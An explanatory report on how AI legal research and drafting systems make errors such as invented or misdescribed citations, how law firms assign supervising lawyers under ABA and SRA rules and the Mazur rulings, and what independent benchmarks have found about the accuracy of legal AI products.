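# Oversight and Reporting Lines for AI Legal Systems

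## AI legal systems, their errors and how legal work is supervised

An AI legal system is software that uses a language model, alone or with other components, to produce legal research, analysis or documents, or to take steps in a legal matter. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others, and it writes by continuing the text it is given. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) traces electronic legal research to a US Air Force project of the 1960s and to LexisNexis, which announced online searching of case law in 1973. Unlike AI legal systems, which write their own documents, those databases returned documents that people had written.

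In legal research, an AI system answers a question of law and cites authority, meaning the statutes, judgments and other sources that support the answer. In drafting, it writes letters, contracts and court filings. In contract review, it compares an agreement's clauses with a client's preferred terms, and in document review, it sorts the thousands of emails and files that parties exchange in a lawsuit. Some systems also take steps in a case, such as sending a demand letter or submitting a claim form. Gultekin-Várkonyi, drawing on reports by a Council of Europe body and the International Bar Association, adds outcome prediction, chatbots that inform the public, and online dispute resolution.

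Lawyers' use of AI has spread quickly. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of law-firm attorneys use AI three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025. In a survey reported by NY Daily Record (2026), research was the most common use at 80%, ahead of document review at 74%. Much of the work is routine. According to Above the Law's *Lessons from the ABA's Second Report* (2025), lawyers use AI more readily for summaries and client alerts than for complex matters that involve confidential information. These figures may be too high, because people who answer surveys about AI probably use it more than people who don't respond.

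### Three designs

The simplest design is a general chatbot. The user types a question and the model generates an answer from patterns it learned in training, without consulting a legal database. Many chatbots can now also search the web, which helps, but the legal material available there for free is incomplete. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that CourtListener, a large non-profit collection of US judgments, has gaps and doesn't show whether a precedent is still good law. Lawyers still use general tools. In a survey reported by NY Daily Record, 55% of firms had general tools and 35% had tools built for legal work.

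Most tools built for legal research follow a second design, retrieval-augmented generation. As Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination-Free?*, the system converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches a legal database for passages with similar numbers, and adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from this combined input. They compare this to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval relies on its training alone, while a retrieval system looks up the case first.

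In a hybrid system, fixed rules control the language model. For example, in a service that recovers unpaid invoices, an ordinary program decides which step comes next, calculates the deadlines and refuses any claim that is too old. The model does narrower jobs, such as finding the date on an invoice or wording a letter within a template, and it cannot skip a step or change a deadline. This leaves fewer places where the model can make things up. But if the model misreads the date, the program will correctly apply its rule to the wrong date, and if the rule itself is outdated, it will cause the same error in every matter.

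### Why a language model can invent a citation

A real citation such as *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, follows a regular pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, and a page number. A model that has processed many thousands of citations can easily reproduce that pattern. But nothing about the names Cinel and Connick implies volume 15 or page 1338, so a model can learn that link only if it appeared often enough in the training text. If the model hasn't learned the link, it still continues with whatever text looks most likely, and produces a correctly formatted citation that refers to no real case.

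Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, most of them at OpenAI, turn this into a mathematical bound. Suppose one used the model's own probabilities to sort a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible but false. Then, for a model fresh from its first stage of training:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, which the paper argues is small at this stage. For citations, V/E should be tiny, since there are thousands of believable wrong volume and page numbers for each correct one. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for arbitrary facts. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get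 at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An obscure judgment that only one document mentions is much like one of those birthdays.

A model could avoid inventing answers by producing "I don't know" whenever the trace was missing, and later stages of training could in principle teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. Of the ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". They would prefer to tell the model to answer only above a stated confidence t and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is closer to how a lawyer would weigh errors. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right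 exceeds 90%.

Retrieval helps by putting the correct citation in the model's input, but it cannot help when the search returns the wrong material. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case by another judge, probably because the case had a party named Luther and often used the word "judge". A question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, returned a source on moral turpitude, a different concept. Similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance because a passage can closely match a question but come from the wrong state or decade.

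A model can misstate a passage even when given the right one. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*, and in another answer it attributed to a court something the defendant had announced. Faulty reasoning of this kind contributed to 61% of the bad answers from Westlaw's tool, while poor retrieval was the most common cause at Lexis+ AI, at 47%. These figures describe the products as they were in spring 2024, which their makers have since changed. Models can still make this kind of error, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) treats misstatement of documents supplied to the model as a distinct danger in legal work. Kalai and colleagues note that the incentive to guess also remains when the search finds nothing useful.

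### Five kinds of error

In the table's example, a tenant sues a landlord for the return of a deposit, and an AI legal system writes a research memo for the tenant's lawyer. The dispute, names and rules are all invented.

| Error | Invented example | Can a reader see it in the memo alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | The memo cites *Orrin v. Castlebay Lettings*. No court ever decided such a case. | Sometimes, if the citation is impossible. Otherwise it takes a search for the case. |
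| False quotation | The memo cites *Pellworth v. Marsk*, a genuine decision, for the words "late return forfeits every deduction". The judgment does not contain them. | No. Someone has to open the judgment and look for the words. |
| Mischaracterised authority | The memo cites *Pellworth* for the rule that a late landlord owes double. The court considered that argument and rejected it. | No. Someone has to read the judgment and understand it. |
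| Outdated law | The memo gives the landlord 30 days to repay. The legislature cut the period to 14 days last year. | Rarely. Someone has to check the later history of the rule. |
| Omitted authority | The memo leaves out a decision of the state's highest court that bars claims by tenants who left without notice, as this one did. | No. Only fresh research will find it. |

Strictly, an invented quotation is also fabricated authority. It needs a separate row because the case it is attributed to is real, so a search for the case does not reveal the error.

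Fabrication gets most of the attention, largely because of *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed six invented opinions. It is also the easiest error to catch. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI, gives the example of a citation to article 1300 of a civil code that ends at article 1260, an error that anyone who knows the code can spot without looking it up. Most fabrications are harder to spot. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania filing in which the Westlaw number was genuine but belonged to a different case, so a checker who confirmed only that the number existed would have missed the error.

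Mischaracterised authority is harder to detect than invented authority, and Magesh and colleagues think this makes it potentially more dangerous. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give an example. A person who has lost a federal civil suit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The answer "yes", citing Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), relies on a real rule on the right subject that does give 30 days. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer contains two of the five errors, because it applies one provision beyond its scope and omits the one that governs. Checking that the citation exists would not reveal either.

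An AI system can present outdated law while citing a current case. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as good law and cited in support the case that had overturned it. Omitted cases are even harder to check for, because there is no citation to look up. The error types that Liu and colleagues drew from real filings all involve a defective citation. The public record of AI errors is probably skewed too, because an invented case is much more likely to get someone caught than an omitted one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one researcher's database of improper AI use in court filings contained 1,058 US cases by the start of June 2026, and notes that these are only the instances in which someone was caught and a court reported it.

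### How a law firm supervises a junior, and what changes with software

Law firms have long had a way to get dependable work from people who make mistakes. A partner gives a trainee a defined question, the facts and a deadline, and the trainee researches the question and writes a memo. The partner asks for the sources of any doubtful propositions, reads the cases the argument depends on, and returns the memo for correction. A licensed lawyer then signs the final document. In a US federal court, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes that signature a certification that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports the filing.

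The person who signs legal work is personally liable for it. A court can sanction the signer, a regulator can discipline them, and a client who loses money through careless work can sue for malpractice. The signer still bears this risk when a trainee does the work. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some version, Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make supervising lawyers responsible for reasonable oversight of junior lawyers and nonlawyer assistants. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists supervisory responsibilities among the main themes of the Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI. In this report, the responsible lawyer is the named, licensed person who answers to the client, court and regulator for the system's work on a matter. The reporting line is the chain from the system's output to the people who must review it, can stop it and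 answer for it.

Very little of what lets a partner rely on a trainee's research applies to AI legal systems. A partner rarely repeats the research, which is tolerable because the partner knows the trainee and may know, for example, that she is careful with cases but careless with dates. The trainee will also admit that she found nothing, because a bluff could end her career, and she can explain how she found an authority.

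An AI legal system has no licence to lose, no assets for a client to claim against and no career at risk. Its developer has assets, but whether a client can reach them is a separate question. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that software has no legal agency, so the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content, whatever tool drafted it. The fear of consequences that keeps a trainee honest can therefore affect only the people around the system.

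AI systems also differ from trainees in how much they produce. A trainee might write one memo in a day, and a partner can read one in a day. Software can write many more, but the partner has no more time to read them. Each document is also becoming more work to check. When Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, the rate of false citations did not fall steadily from one model to the next, and the newer models cited more cases per document and more obscure ones. The early models relied on landmark decisions that other courts had typically cited more than 500 times; for one later model, the median was 105. Obscure cases take longer to verify, and lawyers who filed false citations have already given lack of time as an excuse.

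A trainee who writes about a judgment with assurance and detail has usually read it, so a supervisor can treat good prose as weak evidence of good research. This inference fails for a language model, because the same process generates both accurate and invented paragraphs. Training may make the problem worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the stage that uses human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a run of correct output also raises the danger, because it builds trust just before a fabrication. In their worked example, six correct passages precede a false one. They chose those numbers themselves, and their model has only one of a component that real systems have in large numbers, so their work shows how such a switch could happen but is little evidence of how often it does. Whether or not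 their model is realistic, accurate citations on the first page are poor evidence that later ones are accurate.

Verification means checking a system's output against a source independent of that system. Asking the system whether its citations are real is not enough, because models often have no reliable signal of their own errors. Software does have some advantages over a trainee. It does not tire, and a firm can test it on the same thousand questions before trusting it, which no trainee would accept. People also miss errors. The citation-checking agents that Liu and colleagues built found more than ten typing errors in the citations of appeal briefs written before lawyers had these tools.

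Anyone who uses an AI legal system therefore has to decide who is responsible for its work, how much of that work people must check, and what happens when an error gets past the checks and causes harm. They also need a way to check the work without redoing all of it.

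## Assigning a lawyer to answer for the system

An AI legal system cannot hold a licence to practise law, so a licensed lawyer has to answer for its work. In a small firm, there may be only one candidate. In a larger firm, one partner may have bought the system, an associate may run it, a second associate may edit the draft and another partner may sign it. The reporting line has to connect these people, and their duties depend partly on how the law classifies the system.

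### Four ways of classing the system

A lawyer could treat the system as a tool like a search engine, as a nonlawyer assistant such as a paralegal, as an outside company hired to do part of the work, or as an agent that acts in the firm's name.

| Class | Who has the duty | What the duty is | What the class leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The lawyer who uses it | To use it competently and answer to the client and court for the result | The managers who chose it and set the deadlines |
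| Nonlawyer assistant | The firm's managers and the direct supervisor | To set policies and oversee the work, so that it meets the lawyer's own obligations | The ways in which software differs from a person |
| Outsourced provider | The lawyer or firm that hires the provider | To vet the provider and protect the client's information by contract | Errors in a particular document |
| Agent | The firm | To stand by what the system does within its authority, towards clients and outsiders | Who inside the firm has to check |

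The classes overlap because each covers a different relationship. Suppose a firm rents a system that writes and sends letters demanding payment. The associate who runs it is using a tool, the partner who designed the procedure is supervising work, the firm has a contract with a supplier, and the debtor receives a letter from the firm. Treating the system only as a tool would put all the blame on the associate, even if the partner had left no time to check the letters.

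Comparing an AI legal system to a human assistant makes the partner responsible for supervising it, but the comparison can make supervision look easier than it is. A supervisor can check a paralegal's work less often as her record improves, which is unsafe with a language model.

The comparison of the system to an agent has the weakest legal basis. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the US rules, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because only a person can be an agent. The outcome for outsiders is often similar, since a firm that sends a settlement offer through its software has still sent the offer. The comparison is mainly a useful reminder to limit what the system may send without approval.

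### Supervision under the American rules

The ABA Model Rules divide supervision between managers and direct supervisors. Under Rule 5.1(a), partners and lawyers with comparable authority must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that all its lawyers follow the rules. Under Rule 5.1(b), a lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 gives managers and direct supervisors matching duties over nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or associates with. The nonlawyers' conduct must be compatible with the lawyer's professional obligations.

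Under paragraph (c) of both rules, a lawyer is responsible for someone else's violation only if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or, as a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to act. A partner who never hears about a false citation is therefore not responsible under paragraph (c), which could give partners a reason to stay uninformed. Paragraphs (a) and (b) weaken that incentive, because a firm with no way of discovering errors would struggle to show that it made the reasonable efforts they require.

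Rule 5.3 refers to a nonlawyer as a person, which fits software badly. But in 2012 the ABA changed the rule's heading from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", and the rule's official comment lists internet storage of client information among the outside services that a lawyer must use with care. The rule can therefore apply to a company that supplies software even if it doesn't apply to the software itself.

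In its section on supervision, ABA Formal Opinion 512, the July 2024 opinion on generative AI, requires managers to establish clear policies on the permissible use of the technology. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers and nonlawyers meet their professional obligations when they use it. The nonlawyers in this passage are people using the tool. Many summaries report that the opinion classes AI itself as a nonlawyer assistant, but the supervision section is less direct. Supervisors must also ensure that staff are trained in the ethical and practical use of the AI tools relevant to their work, and in the risks. The ABA's ethics committee suggests that training cover how the technology works, what it can and cannot do, and how to handle client data securely.

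The committee drew its guidance on vendors from older opinions about outsourcing and cloud storage. Those opinions advise lawyers to check a vendor's references and credentials, learn about its security and hiring practices, and obtain a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers should also ask how the vendor screens for conflicts of interest and whether a court could enforce the agreement. The committee extended this advice to AI providers and their tools. A lawyer should investigate a tool's reliability and any limits on liability for it, find out whether it retains client information, and arrange to be notified of a security breach. The opinion's approach to supervision is therefore closer to the outsourcing class than to the assistant class. It deals separately with how much of the output a lawyer must review.

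Some state bars treat AI more like a nonlawyer assistant than the ABA does. In Opinion 24-1, issued six months before the ABA's, the Florida Bar acknowledged that its rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but it applied many of the same standards to generative AI by analogy. Later in 2024, the North Carolina State Bar allowed lawyers to use AI on conditions that include proper supervision when they rely on its work product. State rules bind lawyers, while ABA opinions are only advisory, so a firm should look to its own state first. In practice, the difference is small. A firm that follows Opinion 512 needs a policy, training and a vetted vendor, and a lawyer in Florida or North Carolina must also treat the output itself as something to supervise.

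### Mazur and the delegation of litigation

In England and Wales, a mistake about who is in charge of a case can be a crime. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, including the conduct of litigation, to authorised persons, meaning people and firms with the right licence. An unauthorised person who conducts litigation commits an offence and a contempt of court, although the Act gives a defence to someone who did not know they were committing the offence.

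*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* arose from a law firm's claim against Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Mr Middleton, who was not authorised to conduct litigation, worked on the claim under the supervision of a solicitor, Mr Ashall. On 16 September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that an unauthorised person could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. As Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* explains, the ruling meant that ordinary delegation in law firms might be a crime.

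The Court of Appeal reversed him on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Sir Colin Birss separated two parts of the statutory wording. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim form. To "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. A clerk who issues a claim for a solicitor performs the task, but the solicitor carries on the litigation. Birss relied heavily on the fact that solicitors had delegated work to clerks since Victorian times, and he found no sign that Parliament meant to end the practice in 2007.

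Lady Justice Andrews put the test more simply, as whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If so, the solicitor is conducting the litigation, but if the solicitor is in charge only on paper, the unauthorised person is committing an offence.

The judges also considered how closely a solicitor must supervise a clerk. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents in every case before a clerk starts proceedings, even if a time limit is about to expire and nobody can reach the solicitor. The Solicitors Regulation Authority suggested an exception for simple cases under rigorous controls, and the Law Society adopted it. The court held that the Act does not require this degree of prior approval, and left the details of supervision to regulators. Some work needs approval before each step, but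 for routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample may be enough.

Birss later clarified three paragraphs of his judgment in the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). The press summary of the original version had described appropriate supervision as a condition of lawful delegation. The revised text treats supervision as a matter of professional regulation, so a solicitor who supervises badly risks discipline, but her clerk does not automatically commit a crime. If supervision were so limited that the clerk was really running the case, however, that would still be an offence under Andrews's test.

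Much of what AI legal systems do lies outside this offence. The parties in *Mazur* did not dispute that pre-litigation work, giving legal advice about court proceedings, writing to the other side and gathering evidence are unlikely to count as the conduct of litigation. Issuing a claim and formally serving documents do count. The case therefore matters most for systems that take formal steps in court proceedings.

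### Does Mazur extend to software?

*Mazur* was about a human employee, and the judges framed their answer in terms of unauthorised persons. One argument for extending it to software is that if performing a task is not the same as carrying on litigation, it should not matter whether a clerk or a program performs it, provided that a solicitor directs the work and remains responsible. A program cannot assume any responsibility itself. Birss also observed that delegation improves access to justice by lowering costs, and cheap software could do the same.

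Philip Young, the founder of Garfield.AI, an authorised firm that uses AI to recover small debts, goes further and argues that software cannot conduct litigation at all because it is not a person under the Act. Legal Futures reported his view in *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, published after the High Court ruling and before the appeal. Young has a commercial interest in this answer, though he may well be right about the Act's wording.

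Even so, his argument shows only that the program commits no offence, and someone else might commit one. In *Ndole Assets v Designer M&E Services* (2018), an unauthorised company served a claim form for a party that had no lawyer. The Court of Appeal accepted that a postal worker may deliver a claim form, because that is mechanical work, but held that this company had taken responsibility for service and acted unlawfully. The party's right to conduct its own case did not include a right to delegate it. A company that served the same form through software would be in much the same position, because otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by automating the step it prohibits.

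The extension is also open to doubt when a solicitor is in charge. Birss inferred Parliament's intention from a long and regulated practice of delegating to people, and no such practice existed for language models in 2007. He described a clerk as acting "for and on behalf of" a solicitor, a phrase normally used for someone who can understand and follow instructions. The light supervision he allowed for routine work includes meetings, and a solicitor cannot hold a useful meeting with a program. A clerk may also notice when a claim is no longer routine, which software can easily miss.

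The definition of "carry on" probably extends to software, because it depends on what the solicitor does, not on who or what performs the task. It is less clear that a solicitor may supervise software as lightly as they would an experienced clerk. To show direction and control, a firm should be able to point to actual decisions by the solicitor, such as which claims the system may issue, and to a working method of stopping the system. Being the person who would take the blame is not enough. Until a court rules on the question, the cautious course is for a solicitor to approve each claim before the system issues it.

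### The SRA's warning notice

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on 17 August, starts from the position that AI has no separate legal personality. Solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and relying on AI output is no defence to putting false citations before a court. The notice mostly applies existing professional codes to AI, and the SRA leaves firms to decide how to meet them. A solicitor or firm that disregards the notice risks disciplinary action.

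Under those codes, several people can be accountable for the same document. The solicitor who makes a submission to a court should be satisfied that each case cited is genuine, relevant and helpful to the argument. A supervisor remains accountable for work done through others and must ensure that they are competent, so she may breach the code because of a junior's false citation even if she has never opened the system. The firm needs effective controls, and its compliance officer for legal practice, a post the SRA requires, must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision.

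A firm that classes its AI vendor as an outsourced provider to avoid some of this is relying on a poor comparison. In separate guidance, *Effective supervision*, the SRA accepts that a firm does not have to supervise, in the usual sense, work it has outsourced entirely, for example to a lawyer in another country. That lawyer gives advice and answers for it, while a software vendor usually supplies a system that the firm's own staff operate. The code for firms also makes a firm accountable for work carried out through those it contracts with.

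The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette and the New Law Journal. Its continuing investigations concern inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The reports are not proven breaches, and they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Some came from senior judges and others from solicitors reporting themselves, so the count overrepresents errors that reached a court or that a firm found and disclosed.

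### A false case in Chicago

An Illinois court order from December 2025 concerned a document that one lawyer drafted and another approved. The law firm Goldberg Segalla was defending the Chicago Housing Authority against families who claimed that lead paint in public housing had made their children ill. After a jury awarded $24 million, the firm asked the judge to reconsider. According to Above the Law, the filing supported the firm's argument with *Mack v. Anderson*, an Illinois Supreme Court decision that ChatGPT had invented. Danielle Malaty, a lawyer who had previously published an article on the ethics of AI in the legal profession, took responsibility for the citation.

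Judge Thomas Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Larry Mason, another of its lawyers, to pay $10,000. The local news outlet Cities 92.9 reports that the money went to the opposing law firm. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, Mason had signed off on the motion. Malaty reportedly admitted using ChatGPT and failing to check her work, but the judge did not sanction her. The firm had dismissed her in June.

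If the system were only a tool, Malaty would have been the obvious person to pay, because she used it. The judge instead ordered payment from the lawyer who approved the document and the firm that organised the work, which fits the supervisory model better. The judge may have had other reasons for sparing her, so the result is little reassurance to drafters.

The firm had told the court that one attorney made the error without intending to deceive. That may fairly explain how the false case entered the draft, but the draft still had to pass a final review. When several lawyers handle a document, the drafter can assume that someone will check the cases later, while the final reader can assume that the drafter already has and concentrate on the argument. Both assumptions are understandable, but together they leave the citation unchecked. Adding another reader doesn't help unless someone is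 specifically assigned to look up the cases.

### Putting the assignment in writing

A firm can close this gap by writing down who does each job before the system starts work. The SRA (2026) updated *Effective supervision* on 12 June in response to *Mazur*, expanding it from nine pages to 24 (Legal Futures, *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*). The SRA expects solicitors to record the reasons for their delegation arrangements, and firms that rely on standing procedures should write them down where supervisors and staff can consult them. The Model Rules do not require a particular document, but a firm that has a written record can more easily show that it made reasonable efforts.

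The assignment below is for an invented firm that uses an AI legal system to draft court filings.

| Job | Person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Ms Hale, associate | Runs the system, keeps its output and tells the checker which parts it wrote |
| Checks | Mr Brandt, associate | Opens every cited authority and records beside each citation what he found |
| Signs | Ms Doyle, partner and responsible lawyer | Reads the filing and Mr Brandt's record, and refuses to sign if any citation lacks an entry |
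| Can stop the system | Ms Doyle, or Mr Brandt when she is away | Holds back a document or suspends the system on every matter |
| Receives error reports | Mr Pike, compliance partner | Logs each error, warns other users and decides who must look at earlier work |

Ms Doyle can rely on Mr Brandt's record, but she remains responsible for what she signs, so she has to know what his entry means. "Checked" might mean that he found the case in a database or that he read it and agreed with the description. The assignment should define the word.

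The power to stop the system comes directly from paragraph (c) of the Model Rules, under which a supervisor who learns of a violation in time must act. That power must work in practice, and Ms Doyle cannot stop the system on a Saturday if only the IT department can suspend it and nobody there answers the phone at weekends. She also needs to be able to suspend it on all matters, since others may contain the same error.

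Error reports go to Mr Pike because he neither chose the system nor depends on it to meet his deadlines. A user who finds a false citation can correct it without reporting it, and a colleague might then file the same citation the next day. Mr Pike can connect the two incidents only if staff report errors they caught as well as errors that caused harm.

The document should also list the tasks the system may do, the client information staff may enter and the steps that need a named person's consent. The SRA suggests that firms list the communications that staff must always discuss with a supervisor in draft, such as novel advice and key documents. Firms can use the same list to decide when an AI system must wait for a supervisor.

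Firms can easily misjudge how much work one lawyer can supervise. The SRA asks them to consider how many people each supervisor can oversee effectively, and warns that supervision becomes infrequent and reactive when the number is too high. An AI system would appear on a staff chart as one supervisee even if it produced as many drafts as twenty associates, so the firm should count the documents that reach Mr Brandt each week and compare them with the hours he has. In a one-lawyer practice, the same name appears in every row of the list, but the list still separates checking from signing, which a tired lawyer might otherwise do in a single reading.

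### When business staff use the system directly

In a company, the reporting line may be missing because no lawyer sees the output. For example, the company might let its sales staff ask an AI legal system whether they may accept a customer's changes to a contract. A salesperson then reads the answer and agrees to the changes.

Professional rules cover this situation only in part. The Model Rules count a company's legal department as a law firm, so a general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, has a manager's duties under Rules 5.1 and 5.3. Those duties concern the department's lawyers and the nonlawyers who work for or with them, a group that probably does not include a salesperson using a company tool. The department could less easily deny responsibility for the system's answers if it had written the system's instructions or told staff to rely on the answers.

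In England and Wales, advice on a sales contract is not the conduct of litigation, and an ordinary company is not an SRA-regulated firm with a compliance officer for legal practice. But its solicitors' personal duties still apply. In its warning notice, the SRA tells in-house solicitors to take particular care with tools the business developed, which may not be designed for legal work. It also asks them to consider whether their employer's interest in expanding its use of AI conflicts with their professional duties.

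The legal department therefore has to set the system's limits itself. It can make one lawyer responsible for the system's legal content and have that lawyer write down which contract terms staff may accept on their own. For example, the system might approve payment within 45 days but send any change in a liability cap to a lawyer. The responsible lawyer needs to see staff's questions and the system's answers, and needs the power to switch off legal answers even if the sales department pays for the system. Staff also need to know to report wrong answers to that lawyer, because an IT help desk might treat bad advice on a liability cap as a software fault and close the ticket while the contract remained in force.

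## Testing a system before relying on it

The lawyer who answers for an AI legal system needs to know how often it is wrong on the work she will give it. Vendors publish accuracy figures, and researchers have tested several products independently. Both can help a firm decide which systems to try, but they are based on other people's questions, so the firm also needs its own test.

### The Stanford test of 2024

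Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, registering their questions and method before collecting any answers. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, which had no legal database. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

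An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it declined the question or cited no authority. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and answered 65% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often, but it was accurate on only about 20% because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33%. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to contain a mistake.

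Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them. This is good agreement for legal work, but careful graders using written criteria still differed on about one answer in seven. A firm should expect similar disagreement in its own test.

### What later tests have found

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published its first legal report in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) says the report covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and marking up contracts, and used software to compare the products' work with reference answers. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel beat a group of lawyers on all four tasks it entered, while vLex's Vincent AI beat them on three.

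Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) later tested legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers, and Vals AI put each question to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions within two weeks, without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged about 80% and the lawyers, according to a press release from Alexi, scored 71%.

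The lawyers tended to write short answers, which lost marks for leaving out elements of the reference answer, so their score doesn't mean that they were wrong 29% of the time. They received fewer zero scores than the products did and did better on four of the ten types of question. Questions that involved more than one jurisdiction scored 14 points lower on average, although there were only 14 of them. The choice of products is another weakness. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing.

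A later Stanford test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), does include the two biggest vendors. It put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to tools that survey the law of many states at once. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, when answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, missed 71% of the provisions.

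The same study also produced an unplanned measure of human error. Its answer key came from a survey that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build, answered "yes" on 181 questions where the key had "no". The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right on 135 of these questions. The attorneys had therefore missed a provision on at least 8% of all the questions. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not give the commercial tools the same full review, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

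More recent models still have trouble when no correct authority is available. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 multiple-choice questions that ask which holding (legal ruling) a court cited a case for. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% when the correct holding was always present. Demir tested mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. But lawyers often research points on which no authority exists, and a test that always includes the right answer cannot measure how a system handles them.

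Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight retrieval systems in Luxembourg on the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code (*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, 2026). Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The measured error rate depends heavily on whether a study counts claims or answers. On data protection, only 1.5% of the claims made by one system that used GPT-5 were unsupported, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

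Liu and colleagues compared ChatGPT models and found that about 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures include only citations that matched no case or a different case, not real cases that the model misdescribed.

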